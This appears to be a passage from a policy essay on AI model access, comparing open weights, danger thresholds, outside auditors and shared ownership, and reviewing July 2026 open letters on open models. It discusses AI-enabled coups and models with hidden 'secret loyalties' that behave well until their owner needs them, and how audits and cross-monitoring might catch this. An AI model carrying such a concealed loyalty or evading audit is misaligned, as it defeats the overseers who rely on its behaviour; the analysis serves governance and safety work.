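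Release below a danger threshold means anyone may download a model unless tests show it has dangerous abilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. This protects well against misuse if the tests are good. But some dangerous abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and military planning, would also be useful to a coup leader. If the rule keeps models with these abilities from the public, the developer and the government will still have them.

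Forethought therefore would set different thresholds for different abilities. It suggests sharing strategic advice widely, since most uses of it are beneficial and a monopoly on it would be dangerous. Powerful hacking abilities should go first to the people who protect critical systems. Few people should have the ability to design weapons, but several government bodies should oversee it. The risk of a coup is very high if only one person can use a dangerous ability, but giving it to everybody arms terrorists. Limiting it to a handful of independent institutions can reduce the risk of a coup without adding much to the risk of terrorism.

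Several closed projects could provide that independence. An army could buy its systems from different suppliers, so that a secret loyalty built into one company's systems would not be enough for a coup, and the suppliers' models could monitor one another. This would work only if the suppliers had not used the same AI to design their products. But competition gives each project a reason to skimp on safety, as in the racing model. Rising costs may also reduce the number of projects, whatever the government prefers.

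Outside evaluators can look for both misalignment and secret loyalties. They need to examine more than a model's answers, because a secretly loyal model would behave well until its owner needed it. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the training code with its full change history. Developers would also record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and keep copies in several safe places, so that anyone could later check whether someone had altered the model. Auditors may still fail if the developer's AI is much better at hiding a loyalty than theirs is at finding one, and their warnings achieve little unless someone can act on them.

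Developers could also share only their safety methods and their goals. Krakovna suggested publishing the part of an AI's code that defines its goal, but not the part that makes it good at achieving that goal. Outsiders could then check whether the goal represented society's values but could not run the system. This suits an AI whose programmers write its goal as a formula. A language model acquires its aims in training, so the nearest equivalent is the document in which a company describes how its model should behave. Publishing it tells outsiders which aims the company says it wants the model to have, but the model may have learned different ones.

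Bostrom thought that governments would be more likely to take over the leading AI projects if they could see how capable AI was becoming, because they would know when and where to step in. Publishing the science and code, by contrast, would spread development across more places and leave less for a government to seize. Whether a takeover would be good depends on the government.

Shared ownership is meant to spread the gains from AI without spreading the technology. In 2017 Bostrom suggested that competing developers hold stock in one another, so that each would profit from a rival's success. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) extends the idea beyond developers. One or more corporations would develop AGI, and people in many countries could buy shares in them. The proposal also includes protection against expropriation, stronger corporate governance, a government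 framework for responsible development, and international agreements as far as these are desirable and feasible.

Bostrom describes this as "basically the status quo" in a more complete form, and says he does not hold it with great conviction. He thinks it is more practical than proposals modelled on the Manhattan Project, the European physics laboratory CERN or Intelsat, and that it fits better with people's incentives, especially if AGI arrives soon. It would use long-tested property rights instead of a new institution.

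In the racing model, shared ownership might reduce the risk of disaster. With µ at 1 and full enmity, the model's five equally uninformed teams face an 80% risk. That risk falls to zero if each team values a rival's success at 80% of its own. Ordinary shareholdings would not make teams value their rivals' success that highly, because company leaders also want prestige and influence, and governments want military power. Small investors also don't control a company, so widespread share ownership might not stop its chief executive from planning a coup.

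| Arrangement | Misaligned system | Misuse | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad hosted access | Operator can switch it off if it notices in time | Operator can monitor and block users | Weak protection, since the operator can withdraw access |
| Delayed release of weights | More time for tests, but no recall afterwards | Head start for defenders | Weak during the delay, some help after it |
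| Release below a danger threshold | Keeps the most capable systems in laboratories, where they can still fail | Strong if the tests are reliable | Weak, since the public gets only the less powerful models |
| Several closed projects | Rivals might stop it, but racing makes failure more likely | Depends on the least careful project | Fairly strong if the projects are independent and evenly matched |
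| Outside evaluators | Can find some flaws before release | Can test for dangerous abilities | Can expose a plot if the owner cannot dismiss them |
| Openness about safety methods and goals only | Helps every developer take precautions | Little direct effect | Reveals stated goals, not hidden ones |
| Shared ownership | Less reason to rush | Little direct effect | Spreads profits more than control |

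None of the seven arrangements protects well against all three dangers. Hosted access and thresholds protect best against misuse, but they leave power with the owner. Independent projects help limit the owner's power but make a race more likely. Evaluators complement most of the other arrangements, because thresholds need tests and independent projects can check one another better if each knows what the others have built.

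### The letters of July 2026

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came close to the performance of the leading American systems and prompted a campaign to defend open models. On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The first version, which Nvidia also posted, had 25 signatories, including Meta, Hugging Face, IBM, Mistral and Palantir. By the time Microsoft closed the list, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX.

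The letter asks US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give startups and researchers more computing power. It admits that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace. But it argues that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "a small number of single points of failure".

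This argument works well for customers such as a hospital that depends on one hosted model, which could keep using a downloaded copy if the company withdrew the service. It is weaker when applied to catastrophe, which the letter does not discuss. Giving hospitals copies of a weaker model would not make a misaligned superintelligence in one laboratory less dangerous. The letter's better point on safety is that many researchers can examine an open model and find faults that its developer missed.

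The signatories' business interests differ. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Google and OpenAI mostly sell access to closed models. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI as sharing Anthropic's concerns about open weights. Even the campaign's leaders did not want every model to be open. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models" (Fortune, 2026).

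Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On 27 July, Anthropic published a separate statement by Amodei, who said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He argued that this danger did not depend on whether the government published its models, since the most dangerous one might be a secret model that only its army and security services could use.

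Amodei wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China and to stop companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He rejected the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a sufficiently capable AI might be able to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending people against it would take years even in the best case. He preferred to settle such questions by testing models before release, and said that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

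His proposal is close to release below a danger threshold and shares its weakness. It would keep the most dangerous abilities from terrorists and, if the chip controls worked, from rival governments, but the statement does not explain what would stop an American company or government from abusing them. Astral Codex Ten found the statement ambiguous for another reason. The industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so support for harmless ones might soon apply to few of the best open models.

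A third group wanted to change how fast AI develops. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). An international agreement to pace development would give the world one of the main benefits of a singleton, the ability to wait, without a world government.

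Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but thinks people have accepted centralisation with too little scrutiny. He wants a research commons rather than "openness at all costs". Scientists from many institutions would have state-of-the-art models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. He admits the commons could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but hopes it would find safety methods they overlook. It would also help evaluators by producing more people able to judge what the companies say, but it could not restrain a company whose systems were far better than its own.

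The US government was divided over open weights. Its AI adviser David Sacks championed them, while other officials accused Chinese developers of copying American models. Some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models. Amodei objected that this would do nothing about terrorists or criminals, because they seldom operate as legitimate American businesses. He also said that the administration had moved towards safety testing in recent months. Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the administration was close to releasing a framework for AI policy at the end of July. In August, Astral Codex Ten wrote that opponents of open weights within the administration had not explicitly asked for a full ban.

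Banning only Chinese models would leave American companies more dependent on a few American suppliers, as the open letter warned. It would do little to prevent a seizure of power in the United States, and might make one slightly easier by removing an alternative that the government did not control.

### Promises that a developer can break

Most of the arrangements in the table require someone to keep sharing when it would be more profitable to stop. Bostrom wrote in 2017 that "If a policy of openness is reversible, it cannot serve as a credible commitment". Hosted access, delayed release and thresholds are reversible too, because an operator can close accounts, a developer can extend a delay, and whoever sets a threshold can lower it until nothing useful can be released.

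A company's promise to share access to its AI is credible if the company would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. Suppose that a company would lose $50 billion in fines and customers if it cut off access. It will keep its promise if a monopoly would earn it $10 billion, but perhaps not if a monopoly would earn it $1 trillion. Such promises are therefore least reliable for the most powerful AI, which would make a monopoly more profitable and might also weaken the penalty, since a company with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the court that fined it.

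Open weights seem to avoid this only for models already released, because nobody can take back a model that people have downloaded. Astral Codex Ten argues that only open weights make an AI truly its user's property, and that there are fewer and harder ways to stay free without them. But publishing one model does not oblige a developer to publish the next, as Meta's mixture of open and closed models shows. As a safeguard against monopoly, open release therefore has much the same weakness as the arrangements it is supposed to improve on. A developer cannot undo any harm caused by weights it has published, but it can still keep a later superintelligence for itself.

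Shares are somewhat harder to withdraw because they give investors, including those in other countries, legal rights. Bostrom's 2025 proposal includes protection against expropriation partly for this reason. Shareholders' rights still depend on courts and on a state that enforces their judgments, and a successful coup would probably end both.

The more promising approach is an arrangement that no one person can reverse. Forethought recommends contracts that let both the government and the company veto especially dangerous projects. A government cannot on its own change a supplier's terms of service, and a company that dismissed its auditors would alarm the legislators and agencies that relied on them. A determined leader might remove all these obstacles, but would have to do so while others could still resist. Even modest obstacles might deter people who would seize power only if it were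 easy.

Such rules are easier to agree on early. While nobody knows who will end up with the most powerful AI, even ambitious leaders have a reason to want limits on whoever does, but a leader who gets clearly ahead no longer has that reason.

Bostrom also had a good reason for wanting developers to be able to stop sharing, since one that discovers a danger should not have to publish it. But the same freedom lets an ambitious developer keep a useful model to itself. The law could guarantee evaluators, legislators and several independent agencies access to every frontier model that no single official or company could revoke, and let regulators decide separately, for each model, whether the public may download the weights.
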